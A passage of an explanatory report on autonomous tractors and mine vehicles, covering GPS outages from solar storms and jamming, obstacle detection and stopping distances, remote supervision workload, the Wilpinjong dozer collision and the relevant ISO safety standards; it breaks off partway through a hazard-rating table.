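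Many planters stopped. A Nebraska farmer told 404 Media (*Solar storm knocks out tractor GPS systems during peak planting season*) that all the tractors were sitting at the ends of the fields. A chain of Deere dealers warned that anyone who had planted while GPS accuracy was poor would have problems at harvest. Some farmers could steer by hand and accept crooked rows, but they lost the automatic row shut-offs that keep a planter from seeding the same ground twice. Others could not, including a Minnesota farmer who told MPR News (*Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, 2026) that her Deere had no manual setting for planting.

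Farmers' reports suggested that radio RTK and WAAS failed more often than network RTK and paid satellite corrections. This evidence is weak, and it fits poorly with the 70 m error that Younas and colleagues found using precise point positioning, the general technique behind many paid satellite services. Commercial receivers may have rejected bad signals better, or the farmers who reported may not have been typical.

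UCAR's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions* says that farmers saw their tractors veer 10 to 20 m off course or lose their position completely. These tractors had drivers, who could see the error and take the wheel. A driverless tractor would have had to detect the error itself before it strayed beyond a margin of less than a meter.

The published costs come from a model. Griffin and colleagues multiplied the acres a planter would have covered in four hours by the yield lost to later planting, the number of farms affected and a corn price of $4 a bushel. A 16-row planter covers about 85 acres in that time. For Illinois, the model gives a loss of $2,754 per farm if planting those acres is delayed by one week and $16,526 if it is delayed by three.

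Nobody knew how many farms had stopped, so the model used a range of 25% to 75% of the 158,315 Midwestern farms with satellite guidance. The total loss runs from $69.6 million under the most favorable assumptions to $1.7 billion under the least favorable. The length of the delay matters most, since waiting three weeks costs six times as much as waiting one. Another Illinois study, which the paper cites, found a yield loss of 10% over those three weeks instead of 24%. Using that figure throughout would reduce the $1.7 billion to about $700 million.

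The most often quoted figure, $500 million, appeared in Farm Progress (2024) soon after the storm. The closest estimate from the later model is $565 million, which assumes the smallest share of farms but the longest delay. MPR News reported a loss of more than $1 billion, with an average of $17,000 per affected farm. That average almost matches the three-week loss for an Illinois farm with the larger planter, so it probably reflects a bad case. A total in the hundreds of millions seems reasonable, but it is an estimate of lost production, not a count of actual losses.

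Another severe storm began on the evening of November 11, 2025, and caused GPS errors of more than 10 m in parts of the country. ScienceAlert's *A Solar Storm Caused GPS Chaos Across The US* says it probably cost much less because it fell outside the farming season. The storm did miss planting, but November can still be tillage season in the Midwest, and driverless tillage tractors often work at night. Experts told MPR News that there had been no widespread upgrades since 2024 to prevent a repeat.

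### Jamming near farms

The best-documented recent interference with farm guidance is in southeastern Finland. In early 2025, Agriland reported that the Finnish farmers' union was receiving many complaints about tractor guidance failing and that some land had gone uncultivated. Traficom, the Finnish communications regulator, reports in *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026) that interference rose that spring and included spoofing, but that at ground level it normally caused disruption only very near the eastern border and the eastern Gulf of Finland. The complaints came from the same part of the country, so the two accounts are compatible. Traficom traced the interference to Russia, which it says is protecting its own critical sites.

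Poland faces interference from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on its northern border. Euronews' *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland* (2026) cites a Lithuanian report that the number of spoofing antennas there had grown from a few to several dozen, with a reach of up to 450 km. That reach is plausible for an airliner but not for a tractor, because the signals travel in nearly straight lines. Over flat ground, a receiver 3.5 m up loses sight of a 50 m mast after about 37 km.

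Interference can still affect tractors further away if it reaches the base stations that supply their corrections. According to a Polish government document on Gov.pl, disruptions are becoming more frequent on the national correction network, which has more than 20,000 users a month, many of them in construction and farming.

Guidance failed more completely in Israel after October 2023, when the army jammed satellite signals near the borders to stop drones and missiles. According to CTech, younger workers at Kibbutz Mevo Hama didn't know how to spray or sow without satellite guidance. The kibbutz called back a 73-year-old member who hadn't worked in its fields for 30 years.

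## Detecting people and obstacles and stopping in time

A driverless tractor relies on its perception system to detect people and obstacles that aren't on its map. Satellite positioning can keep the tractor within a few centimeters of its planned line, and the map shows the power poles, but neither shows a child who has just walked in from the road. For the tractor to stop in time, light has to reach a sensor, and software has to identify the light's source and estimate how far away it is. A rule then has to turn that result into a command to stop, and the brakes have to stop the tractor before it reaches the child.

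### From two pictures to a distance

A single camera records an object's direction but not its distance. A stereo pair, two cameras side by side, gets the distance from how far the object shifts between their pictures. The shift is larger for closer objects. If the cameras are a distance *B* apart, their focal length is *f* (in pixels) and the object shifts by *s* pixels, its distance is *Z = fB/s*.

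In an illustrative example that doesn't use Deere's figures, two cameras have a focal length of 2,000 pixels and sit 30 cm apart. A person 24 m away shifts by 25 pixels between their images. If vibration twists one camera by a tenth of a degree, its picture moves by about 3.5 pixels, and the software can put the person nearly 28 m away. With the cameras a meter apart, the person shifts by 83 pixels, and the same twist causes an error of only about a meter. Wider spacing therefore gives better depth at long range, but a wide mount is hard to keep rigid on a tractor that bounces over stubble.

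Deere's first generation used rigid camera mounts. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022), three of its six stereo pairs were on the tractor's nose and three on the cab, facing left, right and backward. Gaurav Bansal, then director of engineering and autonomy at Blue River, described a "safety bubble" that reached about 10 m from the tractor. Three years later, Vision Systems Design gave the range as 16 m. The two figures may measure different things, such as the distance at which the tractor stops for an object and the distance at which the software can identify one.

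The kit Deere released in 2025 has 16 cameras in four pods on the cab roof. Software compares their overlapping views to recalculate each camera's exact position and angle for every frame. Willy Pell of Blue River said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *CES 2025* that this turned "mechanical intelligence" into software.

The range rose to about 24 m, which let the tractor work 40% faster, at up to 12 mph, and pull tools twice as wide. Repairs also became quicker, because replacing the cable to the old front cameras took 16 hours of threading wire through the hood.

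Wide tools need the extra detection range as much as high speeds do. A 64-foot cultivator extends 9.75 m to each side of the tractor's center line. With a range of 10 m from the cab, the software can detect a person standing in the path of the wing tip only when the cab is about 2 m from drawing level with them. With a range of 24 m, it can detect them nearly 22 m ahead. In both cases, the tool has a few more meters to travel before it reaches the person because it trails behind the cab.

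### Why Deere chose cameras and others add lidar or radar

Deere chose stereo cameras mainly because of cost. Joe Liefer, who managed the company's autonomy products, said it picked them because they measure depth cheaply, according to Jensen's *John Deere Unveils Fully Autonomous Tractor*. Pell said a camera-only kit is also easier to roll out of a factory, which helps farmers adopt it quickly. Cameras also record color and fine detail, which help software tell a rock from a clod of earth.

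"If the human eye cannot see it, neither can a stereo camera," Liefer acknowledged in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Deere Advances In-Field Autonomy*. When dust blocks the view, the tractor has to detect the blockage and stop. This is sensible for tillage, because a stopped tractor in an empty field harms nobody and the work can wait. But it protects people only if the software recognizes every blockage, including a partial one such as mud over half a lens.

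Lidar times the reflections of its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark. Caterpillar uses it on mine trucks. In Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), company consultant Jagath Samaraweera described a unit with 64 lasers that fires more than a million times a second while spinning ten times a second. He called lidar the best perception system available and said it lets Caterpillar's trucks run faster than its competitors'. He said the trucks at first stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust, but that because of machine learning they no longer even slowed down for it. Caterpillar gave no figure for real obstacles that the improved software missed.

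Dust interferes with lidar because each pulse has to cross the cloud twice. NODAR, a company that sells stereo cameras, tested both sensors by blowing concrete dust in front of a small cart. *In the Dusty Fields of Autonomous Farming* (AgriTechTomorrow, 2023) reports that the cameras returned nearly 90% of their distance points in mild dust, against 40% for the lidar. Both sensors lost most of their points in heavy dust, when the cameras returned a little over 20% and the lidar less than 10%. NODAR had an obvious interest in the result, and it counted distance points rather than people detected.

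Software can filter some of the dust out of lidar data. Dust usually sends back faint, scattered reflections, and *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes a filter that flags points below a brightness threshold set for each lidar. In its experiment, a vehicle raised a dense dust cloud in front of traffic cones and a mannequin, and the filter could separate them from the dust because they reflected more strongly. But dark, wet clothing may also reflect faintly, so a threshold high enough to prevent every stop caused by dust might also filter out a person wearing it.

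Radar uses radio waves, which pass through dust much better. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) recommends combining radar with cameras because radar's coarse resolution makes it hard to identify detected objects. In a test described in *Multi-Objective Association Detection of Farmland Obstacles Based on Information Fusion*, a camera network trained on farm obstacles missed cars and electric motorcycles because they weren't among its training categories. The radar detected them as objects of unknown type, which is enough information to stop.

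Deere adds lidar where the work justifies it. Its orchard tractor has lidar in all three sensor pods, to follow the row and to tell obstacles from branches. Igino Cafiero, who directs that program, said the machine is worth far more to growers than its sensors cost. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* lists cameras, radar and physical bumper bars on a rival kit. A bumper works in any dust, but only after the machine has touched somebody, so it is useful mainly at very low speed.

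### Turning a picture into a decision to stop

The cameras in Deere's first-generation system took a new set of pictures three times a second. A neural network, software that learns patterns from labeled examples, received each pixel's red, green, blue and distance values. It then assigned the pixel to one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects (including people, animals, vehicles and rocks) and the implement behind the tractor.

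Pell explained in Precision Farming Dealer's *Autonomy Goes Mainstream with Deere's Autonomous 8R Tractor* that the tractor stops for anything its network doesn't classify as sky, ground or tree. It would stop for a sofa, for example, even if no sofa had appeared in the training data. This is safer than a list of things to stop for, since nobody can list everything that might turn up in a field.

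The same rule stops the tractor for harmless things. Pell recalled that at night, a single moth flying into the lights could halt a 40,000-pound machine. Birds caused trouble by day. *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (Miller, 2023) reports that Deere added a class called "floaters" and programmed the tractor to keep going when it detected one.

Each such exception gives the network a new way to make a dangerous mistake. If it labels part of a person as a bird, the tractor can keep driving. The implement class carries a similar risk, because the tractor must not stop for its own tool but must stop for a mechanic leaning over it. Deere can reduce these errors by training the network on more examples. By 2023 it had about 500 million images, roughly 500,000 of them labeled by people, and it collected a new one whenever a tractor stopped.

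Some images are ambiguous even to a person. Miller's example is a dark strip that might be a shadow or a ditch. The first-generation tractor stopped in such cases and sent the images to human reviewers.

Bansal said the tractor performed better at night because its lamps give constant light, while the sun and shadows keep changing, but he gave no figures. Deere still had to add lamps behind the implement, where drivers had rarely needed to look. A low sun is harder to handle than darkness, and Power & Motion's *Perception Systems Guide the Path to a Fully Autonomous Tractor* (2022) quotes a Deere engineer's estimate that farmers spend about a third of the day driving into it.

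### How far the machine travels before it stops

Once the software detects an obstacle, it sends a stop request to the tractor's controller, which applies the brakes. Dealers also fitted first-generation tractors with a redundant braking system, a backup that Deere already sold in Europe. The total distance the machine covers is

*d = vt + v²/2a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

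| Assumed case | Speed | Delay | Deceleration | During delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 12 km/h | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 1.7 m | 2.8 m | 4.4 m |
| Haul truck | 40 km/h | 1 s | 2 m/s² | 11.1 m | 30.9 m | 42 m |

All the inputs are assumptions, not manufacturers' figures. Half a second is a slightly optimistic reaction time for Deere's first generation. If a person stepped into view just after the cameras took one set of pictures, the next set could be a third of a second away, and processing took another tenth. That leaves less than a tenth of a second for the brakes to respond.

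Speed matters most because braking distance grows with its square. At 12 mph, the top speed of Deere's second generation, the tractor in the table would need 9.9 m to stop. If loose soil halved the deceleration, it would need 17 m. That is beyond the first generation's detection range but within the second's.

The haul truck must detect obstacles from much farther away. On a 10% downhill grade, gravity cancels about half the assumed braking, and the total stopping distance rises from 42 m to about 71 m. If the truck could detect obstacles only within 24 m, it could go no faster than about 29 km/h on level ground and still stop in time. This helps explain why lidar appeals to a company that sells fast mine trucks.

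The formula also assumes that the person stands still. The tractor takes about 2.2 seconds to stop from 12 km/h, and in that time a person walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.3 m. The tractor therefore has to detect that person from at least 7.7 m away.

### Missed detections and false stops

A driverless tractor can fail to react to a person or obstacle, which is a missed detection, or halt when nothing dangerous is there, which is a false stop. The network gives each object a score, and engineers choose the score at which the tractor stops. Lowering this threshold detects more people but also causes more false stops for shadows, dust and blowing cornstalks.

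Suppose that a low threshold finds 90% of the people in a test but raises 100 false alarms, while a higher one finds 85% and raises only 10. An engineer who chose the higher threshold would accept 50% more missed people in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Even a low rate of false alarms would stop a tractor often, because it takes so many pictures. Six camera pairs at three frames a second produce 64,800 stereo images an hour. If one image in 100,000 caused a false stop, the tractor would halt about every hour and a half. Engineers can require an object to appear in several frames before the tractor brakes, which filters out brief detections such as a passing moth. But each extra frame takes a third of a second, and a tractor at 12 km/h travels another 1.1 m in that time.

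Deere's technology chief, Jahmy Hindman, told Reichenberger that debris blowing across the cameras' view stops the tractor. To reduce these false stops, experienced users lay out their fields so that the tractor drives with or against the prevailing wind. Stops caused by dust now take less effort to handle because, as the dealer's product manager Tyler Zima told Kramer, the tractor restarts on its own when the dust clears.

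Taking many pictures would make the network very unlikely to miss a person in all of them if each miss were independent of the others. For a network that misses a person in 10% of frames, the chance of missing that person in ten consecutive frames would then be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

But misses in successive frames are not independent. Somebody in a brown coat crouching behind tall stubble looks much the same in the tenth frame as in the first, so a network that misses them once will probably miss them again. Suppose the network can never detect one person in a hundred, and misses the other 99 independently in 10% of frames. The chance of missing a given person in all ten frames is then about 1%, which is 100 million times higher than if the network missed everyone independently in 10% of frames. Yet the average miss rate per frame rises only from 10% to 10.9%, so the two systems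 would look almost the same in a test that measured only the share of frames missed.

A tractor may not get ten frames before it has to brake. The first-generation tractor had a 10 m safety bubble and a stopping distance of 4.4 m, which left 5.6 m in which to detect somebody. At 12 km/h and three frames a second, it covered that distance in five frames.

The independence assumption also matters in safety models. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a person approaching a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet lamps, with a danger zone of 3 m. The best detector in the model has a 99% chance of detecting the person at each step. The ordinary one has a 40% chance beyond 7 m and a 70% chance between 3 and 7 m. These probabilities were assumed in order to compare designs, not measured. The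 model also treats detection at each step as independent, so it can't represent a person whom the detector never recognizes.

### What field experiments have measured

*Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers* (Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé et al., 2026) reports an experiment with a two-tonne rover that weeds French fields at up to 1.2 m/s. The rover's lidar is mounted 80 cm above the ground so that the crop doesn't keep stopping it, but this means it can't detect anything shorter, which could include a fallen person or a small child.

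The team added a camera and trained a network on 5,400 pictures of rapeseed with no obstacles. The network learned to reconstruct a normal field. When it reconstructs part of a new picture badly, the software treats that part as a possible obstacle, so nobody has to supply examples of every object in advance. The test pictures contained tarpaulins, fence posts, hoses, pieces of wood and, occasionally, people.

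The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen picture with an obstacle gets a higher score than a randomly chosen picture without one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

| Version | Time per image | AUROC in rapeseed | AUROC in corn | Stopping distance at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 64 ms | 0.973 | 0.880 | 0.63 m |
| Light | 14 ms | 0.950 | 0.823 | 0.57 m |

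The light version is more than four times as fast, but it shortens the stopping distance by only 6 cm. With either network, the rover takes 100 ms to capture the picture and 70 ms to move the data. The total delay falls from 341 to 291 ms. Advertised gains in network speed may therefore make little difference to how soon a machine stops.

The drop in corn is more worrying, because corn is also a row crop and the team recorded both crops in the same French district. Some of the errors came from small shadows unlike any in the rapeseed pictures. PatchCore, an existing industrial method, scored slightly higher than the new one in rapeseed, at 0.977, and dropped less in corn, to 0.917. These scores don't show how often a rover would miss an obstacle, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a rover has to run at one of them. Since the pictures contain so few people, the scores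 mostly measure how well the network finds rubbish and posts.

In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination*, Bell (2019) surveyed the safety systems of earlier robots and tested several ways for orchard robots to detect people. The most reliable method used lidar to detect the bright reflection of high-visibility vests. Within 4 m, it found everyone wearing a vest and raised no false alarms. At 1.4 m/s, the top speed of the project's pollinating robot, 4 m is ample distance to stop. But the method doesn't protect a visitor without a vest, and Bell proposed combining several kinds of sensor so that no single cause could make them all fail.

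Public collections of farm images let researchers compare detectors, but each covers only a small part of what a tractor might encounter. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) introduced what it described as the first public off-road benchmark for detecting people, with stereo video from two vehicles in two farm settings. It warned against assuming that progress on city streets would carry over to farms.

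*FieldSAFE* (2017) covers posture and children better. A tractor carrying cameras, a thermal camera, lidar and radar mowed a 3.3-hectare Danish field for about two hours. Four people walked at random across its path, sometimes sitting or lying down, among adult and child mannequins. But the data come from one grass field on one October day, and the only children were motionless mannequins, so a detector could do very well on this data and still fail with a running child or in standing corn.

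*A Novel Dataset for Evaluating and Alleviating Domain Shift for Human Detection* (2022) describes a later collection of about 8,000 pictures that a field robot took during ordinary work, few of which were useful. Researchers labeled 805 of them, and only 158 contained people. They discarded another 13 because the people in them had not agreed to appear. The collection is mainly for studying how detection loses accuracy in new surroundings, as the weeding rover's did in corn.

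Studies of dust and animals are mostly separate from these collections. *RB-Dust* (2023) tested software that removes dust from pictures taken during tillage. The software restored edges and objects well in thin dust but reached its limits in dense dust, where it is most needed.

*Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* reports nearly 100% detection even at the highest test speeds, but poor results for a chicken in the densest grass. The grass blocked the view, and the feathers held in the bird's heat. Visibility through the crop mattered more than speed. Similarly, a better neural network can't detect a child in tall corn if leaves block every line of sight. The paper's recordings came from a single day of stable weather, and hot sun could make animals harder to distinguish from grass.

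Repeatable tests would make it easier to compare machines. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021) describes an outdoor stand built on a farm to test commercial sensors against a human-shaped target. Such a stand can repeat the same encounter in sun, rain and darkness, which almost never happens in ordinary fieldwork.

### Deere's missing detection rates

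Deere does not appear to have published how often its system misses a person or how often it stops when nothing is in the way. Its product page says that a processor evaluates every pixel and decides in about 100 milliseconds whether the ground ahead is safe to drive over, but a fast decision can still be wrong. Pell has claimed "a very high degree of safety", and Hindman has said customers expect the machine to be at least as safe as one with a driver, but neither gave an error rate.

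The acreage figures don't show how often the system misses a person. According to Mobility Engineering Technology, 35 second-generation tractors covered more than 50,000 acres in their first pilot season. At the 325 acres a day that Deere quoted for its first model, this is about 3,700 hours. Bansal said in John Deere's *Gaurav Bansal Helps Make Autonomous Tractors a Reality* that a field often has one tractor and no pedestrians. If someone walked in front of a tractor once every 500 hours, the pilot would have included about seven encounters, too few to tell whether the system misses one person in ten or one in a hundred.

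## Supervising machines from a distance

When a driverless tractor stops for something in its path, a remote supervisor has to decide whether it may move again. The supervisor also starts the job, answers alerts, checks the camera images, and goes to the field or sends somebody when the images aren't enough. Farmers acting as supervisors are usually doing other work between alerts. They can correct a false stop because the tractor alerts them to it, but they get no alert when it fails to detect a person.

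### Running a tractor from a phone

The supervisor of Deere's tillage kit is normally the farmer, using the Operations Center Mobile phone app. Tyler Zima, the dealer's product manager, told Kramer that the app offers to start the job once the farmer has set it up in the cab and walked about 150 feet away. The farmer swipes across the screen, and the tractor honks, flashes its lights and sets off. Michael Porter of Deere said in Kramer's *The Future of Farming* (2025) that the farmer has to be in the field for this, so somebody can look around the machine at least at the start.

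After that, the farmer can be anywhere with a signal. The app shows live video and lets the farmer adjust the speed and the tool's depth, pause the tractor, or have it wait at the field entrance for fuel. One of the dealer's customers drove into town for his daughter's volleyball game and checked the phone now and then while his tractor ran for three or four hours.

Deere calls an unplanned stop a "demotion", and the next step depends on the cause. If dust covers about 70% of the cameras' view, the tractor waits and restarts by itself when the air clears. If it meets an object it can't drive over, it sends five pictures to Blue River, whose staff decide what happens next. Often the tractor then drives around the object and returns to its line on the other side. But if it stops for a person or a vehicle, nobody can restart it remotely, and an operator has to come back to the field. This rule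 is sensible because a person in a picture may have walked behind the tool since the camera took it.

Blue River has been involved in this since the first generation. In 2022 Gaurav Bansal told Vision Systems Design that several people reviewed the pictures independently and restarted the tractor only if they all agreed that the alarm was false. The process took about 23 seconds. Requiring agreement protects against one tired reviewer's mistake, but it gives less protection to a person the pictures don't show clearly, because every reviewer sees the same pictures.

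Deere also does part of the supervisor's work. If 1,000 tractors each sent a set of pictures twice an hour, and three reviewers each spent 23 seconds on every set, Deere would need about 38 people reviewing pictures without a break.

### One mine controller and 25 trucks

A mine controller works full time at a desk with several screens. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) quotes one who said that a controller looks after 25 trucks on average and also plans their work. "It's relentless," the controller said. One person can cover so many trucks because the central system handles the traffic and crews in the pit deal with what the controller can't fix remotely. Controllers also depend on those crews for information. For example, they can't feel that a ramp is slippery, so someone in the pit has to tell them before they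 can slow the trucks down.

Several controllers who had worked with both kinds of truck had expected automation to make their jobs easier, but it made them harder. They handled radio and phone calls while colleagues came to the desk with questions, and typed reports on events the software had already recorded. Some worked for six hours or more without a break because no trained replacement was available.

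Driverless loaders in underground mines need more attention than driverless trucks. An operator fills each bucket by remote control, and the loader then drives to the dump and back on its own. At Northparkes, an Australian mine, crews found that one person could run four loaders but got too tired, so they settled on three.

### How many machines one person can watch

John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* advertises that one person can manage multiple machines, and Porter put the number at two or three. The workload is easy to estimate:

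*busy minutes per hour = machines × stops per machine per hour × minutes per stop*

If each machine stops twice an hour and each stop takes three minutes of the supervisor's time, five machines keep the supervisor busy for 30 minutes of every hour, and ten take up the whole hour. These rates are illustrative, not Deere's.

Some stops coincide, even though the supervisor is busy only half the time. The other four tractors take up 24 minutes of each hour, so when one tractor stops, there is about a 40% chance that the supervisor is already dealing with another. The tractor then has to wait, typically for a minute or two. This does little harm in a field, where, as Jensen reported, a stopped machine doesn't risk a rear-end collision as a car would. The greater danger is that a supervisor with two more alerts waiting will clear the first one after only a glance.

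Delays grow quickly if the supervisor is also driving a grain truck. Suppose all five tractors are running when the truck leaves, the trip takes 20 minutes, and the supervisor doesn't check the phone while driving. If stops come at random, each tractor has about a 51% chance of running for the whole trip. On average, two or three will have stopped by the time the truck arrives. All five will still be running on about one trip in 28.

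A stop that requires someone to go to the tractor takes much longer to clear. If the field is 15 minutes away, the round trip takes as long as ten ordinary stops. One such trip a day for each of the five tractors would add an average of 15 minutes of work to every hour of a ten-hour day. The supervisor also has to refuel the tractors and drive them between fields.

Fewer stops help a great deal. Zima's rule of thumb is that driverless tillage makes sense if the farmer can leave the machine for at least two hours. If each tractor stopped only once every two hours, all five would take up seven and a half minutes of the supervisor's time each hour, and each would have an 85% chance of running throughout the grain trip. The mine controller's 25 trucks are plausible for the same reason, since at three minutes a stop they would fill half the controller's time if each needed help once every two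 and a half hours. Fewer stops don't save much labor, though, if the law requires somebody to watch the tractor continuously.

### The Wilpinjong collision

On May 27, 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into a staffed excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The mine had four large Caterpillar dozers that pushed waste rock off the coal in parallel lanes, called slots. An operator in a trailer made the first push in each slot by remote control, and the dozer then repeated it alone. After 12 passes without intervention, the dozer could not continue until the operator reconnected to it.

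According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), a trainee was supervising three dozers on the day of the collision, with an experienced operator instructing. The fourth dozer was under maintenance. Behind the slots, a 120-tonne excavator was clearing loose rock from a steep face. Its operator discussed his plans with the trainee and the instructor after lunch, but they didn't go over where each dozer was working. He believed all three dozers had moved to the southern end.

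At 1:30 p.m. he began working south along the rock face, behind a bank of loose material that separated him from the slots. About ten minutes later he passed the end of the bank and entered slot 16, where a dozer was reversing toward him.

The trainee was watching another dozer about 50 m away. When the third dozer stopped pushing, the trainee switched to it and began looking for the fault. The reversing dozer hit the excavator and shoved it about 1.5 m sideways into the base of the rock face, then hit it several more times as it kept driving toward its programmed position. The dozer's tracks eventually lost their grip. After they had slipped for five seconds, the control system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, about 14 seconds after it first hit the excavator.

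The excavator's operator had tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. By the time he reached the trainee on another channel, the dozer had stopped. He was unhurt but couldn't climb down safely because the collision had damaged the ladder.

The trainee's main screen showed four camera views from the selected dozer, and a small side panel showed two from each of the others, including the one in slot 16. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that the necessary information was available, but not in a form that helped the supervisor follow what was happening. They add that people are very poor at watching for rare events, and find it understandable that someone busy with a fault on one dozer missed a collision involving another.

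The system's map didn't show the excavator. The excavator lacked Caterpillar's positioning equipment, and a damaged sensor had disabled a second system. An overhead camera could have covered the area, but nobody had reset it that day, and its picture shared a screen with other software. The mine also had two geofences. One triggered an alarm when a suitably equipped vehicle crossed it, and the other stopped dozers from leaving. Neither helped, because the excavator had been inside both throughout the shift.

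The mine relied mainly on a procedure that barred staffed machines from any slot where a dozer was working. The bank was supposed to mark the limit, and the excavator's operator was to use the radio and keep the dozers in sight. But the bank was missing at slot 16, a heap of excavated rock blocked his view, and the conversation after lunch had misled him about where the dozers were. The mine had earlier considered collision avoidance equipment for staffed machines but judged it not reasonably practicable. It had also expanded from one dozer in 2015 to four in 2018, and its risk assessment did not cover whether the extra machines and movements required more protection.

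After the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that shares its position with the dozers. A dozer now triggers an alert if it comes within 25 m of the excavator and stops if it comes within 20 m. It also stops if the excavator enters the dozer's slot. Staffed machines must stay at least two slots away. The overhead camera has its own screen. Everyone who enters the area carries a device that can stop every dozer within 400 m.

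The automatic stop is probably the best of these changes because it works even if the supervisor is looking elsewhere. But it protects only machines that carry the equipment, so a worker on foot still has to notice the dozer in time and press the button.

### Other human problems and how designers respond

People who receive many false or trivial alarms start to ignore real ones. The loaders at Northparkes sent operators so many fault messages, each requiring acknowledgement, that at least one operator failed to react to a critical error. The mine then cut the messages that mattered only to engineers setting up the system. Deere's automatic restart after dust and its software category for birds also reduce unnecessary alarms.

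Some people trust the machine too much. In one incident in Western Australia, a driverless truck braked for a light vehicle at an intersection. The light vehicle's driver carried on less than 10 m in front of the truck and didn't report the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably relied on the truck to stop. They recommend teaching workers the machines' limits, including how quickly they can stop, and enforcing the road rules. Designers can also limit what supervisors can do by tapping a screen. Deere, for example, requires somebody to visit the field after a machine stops for a person.

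People who only supervise gradually lose the skill to take over. At some coal mines that cut long underground faces with automated machinery, crews alternate between the control room and underground work to keep in practice. Deere's kit lets farmers do something similar by driving their tractors themselves on some days.

Mode confusion happens when someone thinks a machine is in one operating mode but it is in another. A worker calibrating a mine truck accidentally switched it to manual, and 15 seconds later it drove up the bank beside the road. On one remotely operated drill, the buttons of a game controller do different things in each of three modes. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest using sounds to tell operators which mode a machine is in, so they don't have to look at a screen. People near the machine also need to know its mode, since driverless trucks have moved while workers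 were boarding them. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the current international safety standard for automated farm machines, covers both visual and audible signals.

### When the data link drops

A supervisor can't receive alerts or send commands without a data link. Deere's tractors normally use the cellular network, and John Deere's *Autonomy Ready* page describes a paid service called JDLink Boost for places with poor coverage. Zima said the equipment for driverless tillage includes a Starlink satellite connection. A second link makes a complete outage less likely, but the tractor still needs a rule for what to do if both fail, and Deere's page doesn't give one.

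How a machine should respond to a lost connection depends on what it uses the connection for. A mine truck that needs a central system's permission to move should stop as soon as it loses contact, because another vehicle may now have permission to use the same road. A tillage tractor carries its route and obstacle detection on board, so it can keep working safely for a while, but meanwhile nobody can stop it remotely or learn that it has broken down. A reasonable compromise would be for the tractor to finish its current pass and wait at the end, or to stop sooner if it detects another problem.

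The supervisor's system can send a short signal at regular intervals, which the tractor uses to check the link. If the signal doesn't arrive within a set time, the tractor treats the link as lost. At 12 mph, the tractor travels almost 11 m in two seconds, so even a two-second limit is too long to protect somebody standing just ahead. The tractor therefore has to be able to detect people and stop without help from the link.

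Restoring the link can also be dangerous. In February 2019, a driverless truck reversing at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia lost its connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it. The driverless truck stayed still at first, then reversed into the parked one. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some kind of failure involving communications. A safer design would discard the old command after an outage and require a new check of the surroundings before the machine moves.

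An intruder could misuse the link that lets a supervisor control a machine. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues write that security breaches have already occurred and that the risk will grow. Manufacturers can require proof of who sent each command, and can keep the obstacle stop and the geofence under the machine's own control so that no remote command can switch them off.

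## Showing that a machine is safe enough before it is sold

A remote supervisor gets no alert when a machine fails to detect somebody, so the manufacturer has to show before the sale that such failures will be rare. Engineers call the written argument for this, together with its evidence, a safety case. It lists the ways the machine could hurt somebody, rates the risk of each, and shows that the protection against it is good enough. Accident-free hours of operation can support the argument, but an enormous number are needed to prove much.

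### The standards for farms and mines

The main standard for automated farm machines is ISO 18497. Its 2024 edition has four parts, which cover general design principles, obstacle detection, keeping the machine inside its operating zone, and ways of checking the result. It excludes forestry and public roads. It does not use the six levels of automation used for cars, because farm machines vary too much for levels to describe their risks. The principles are general, and the committee expects further standards to add requirements for particular machines.

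*Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (ISO 25119, Part 2, 2019) covers functional safety, the engineering discipline of keeping the risk from control system failures acceptably low. It gives a method for working out how reliable the safety functions of electronic control systems have to be. The manufacturer must set the required reliability unless a standard for the particular machine does.

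Driverless machines in mines and construction have their own standard, ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019). It covers the infrastructure as well as the machines, which makes sense for trucks that a central system directs. ISO confirmed the standard as current in 2024.

### Listing and rating the hazards

One way engineers avoid missing a hazard is to take each function and ask what happens if it fails in each of a standard set of ways. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) did this for driverless vehicles in a depot and listed eight hazards. The types of failure it used were loss of the function, too much of it, too little of it and intermittent operation. For a tractor's brakes, "too little" might mean that they slow the tractor without stopping it.

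A fault tree works backward from an accident to its possible causes. *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop* (2021) includes a preliminary safety case for a driverless combine. The researchers consulted an engineer from AGCO and found that collision and fire carried the highest risks. Their fault tree for collision includes an obscured camera and a weakened lidar. If either fault alone can cause the accident, the probability of an accident is roughly the sum of the two faults' probabilities. If both have to happen, an engineer can multiply the probabilities only if the faults are independent, and they may not be, because one cloud of dust can obscure both sensors.

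ISO 25119 then rates each hazard on three scales:

| Rating | Severity | Exposure, as a share of operating time | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
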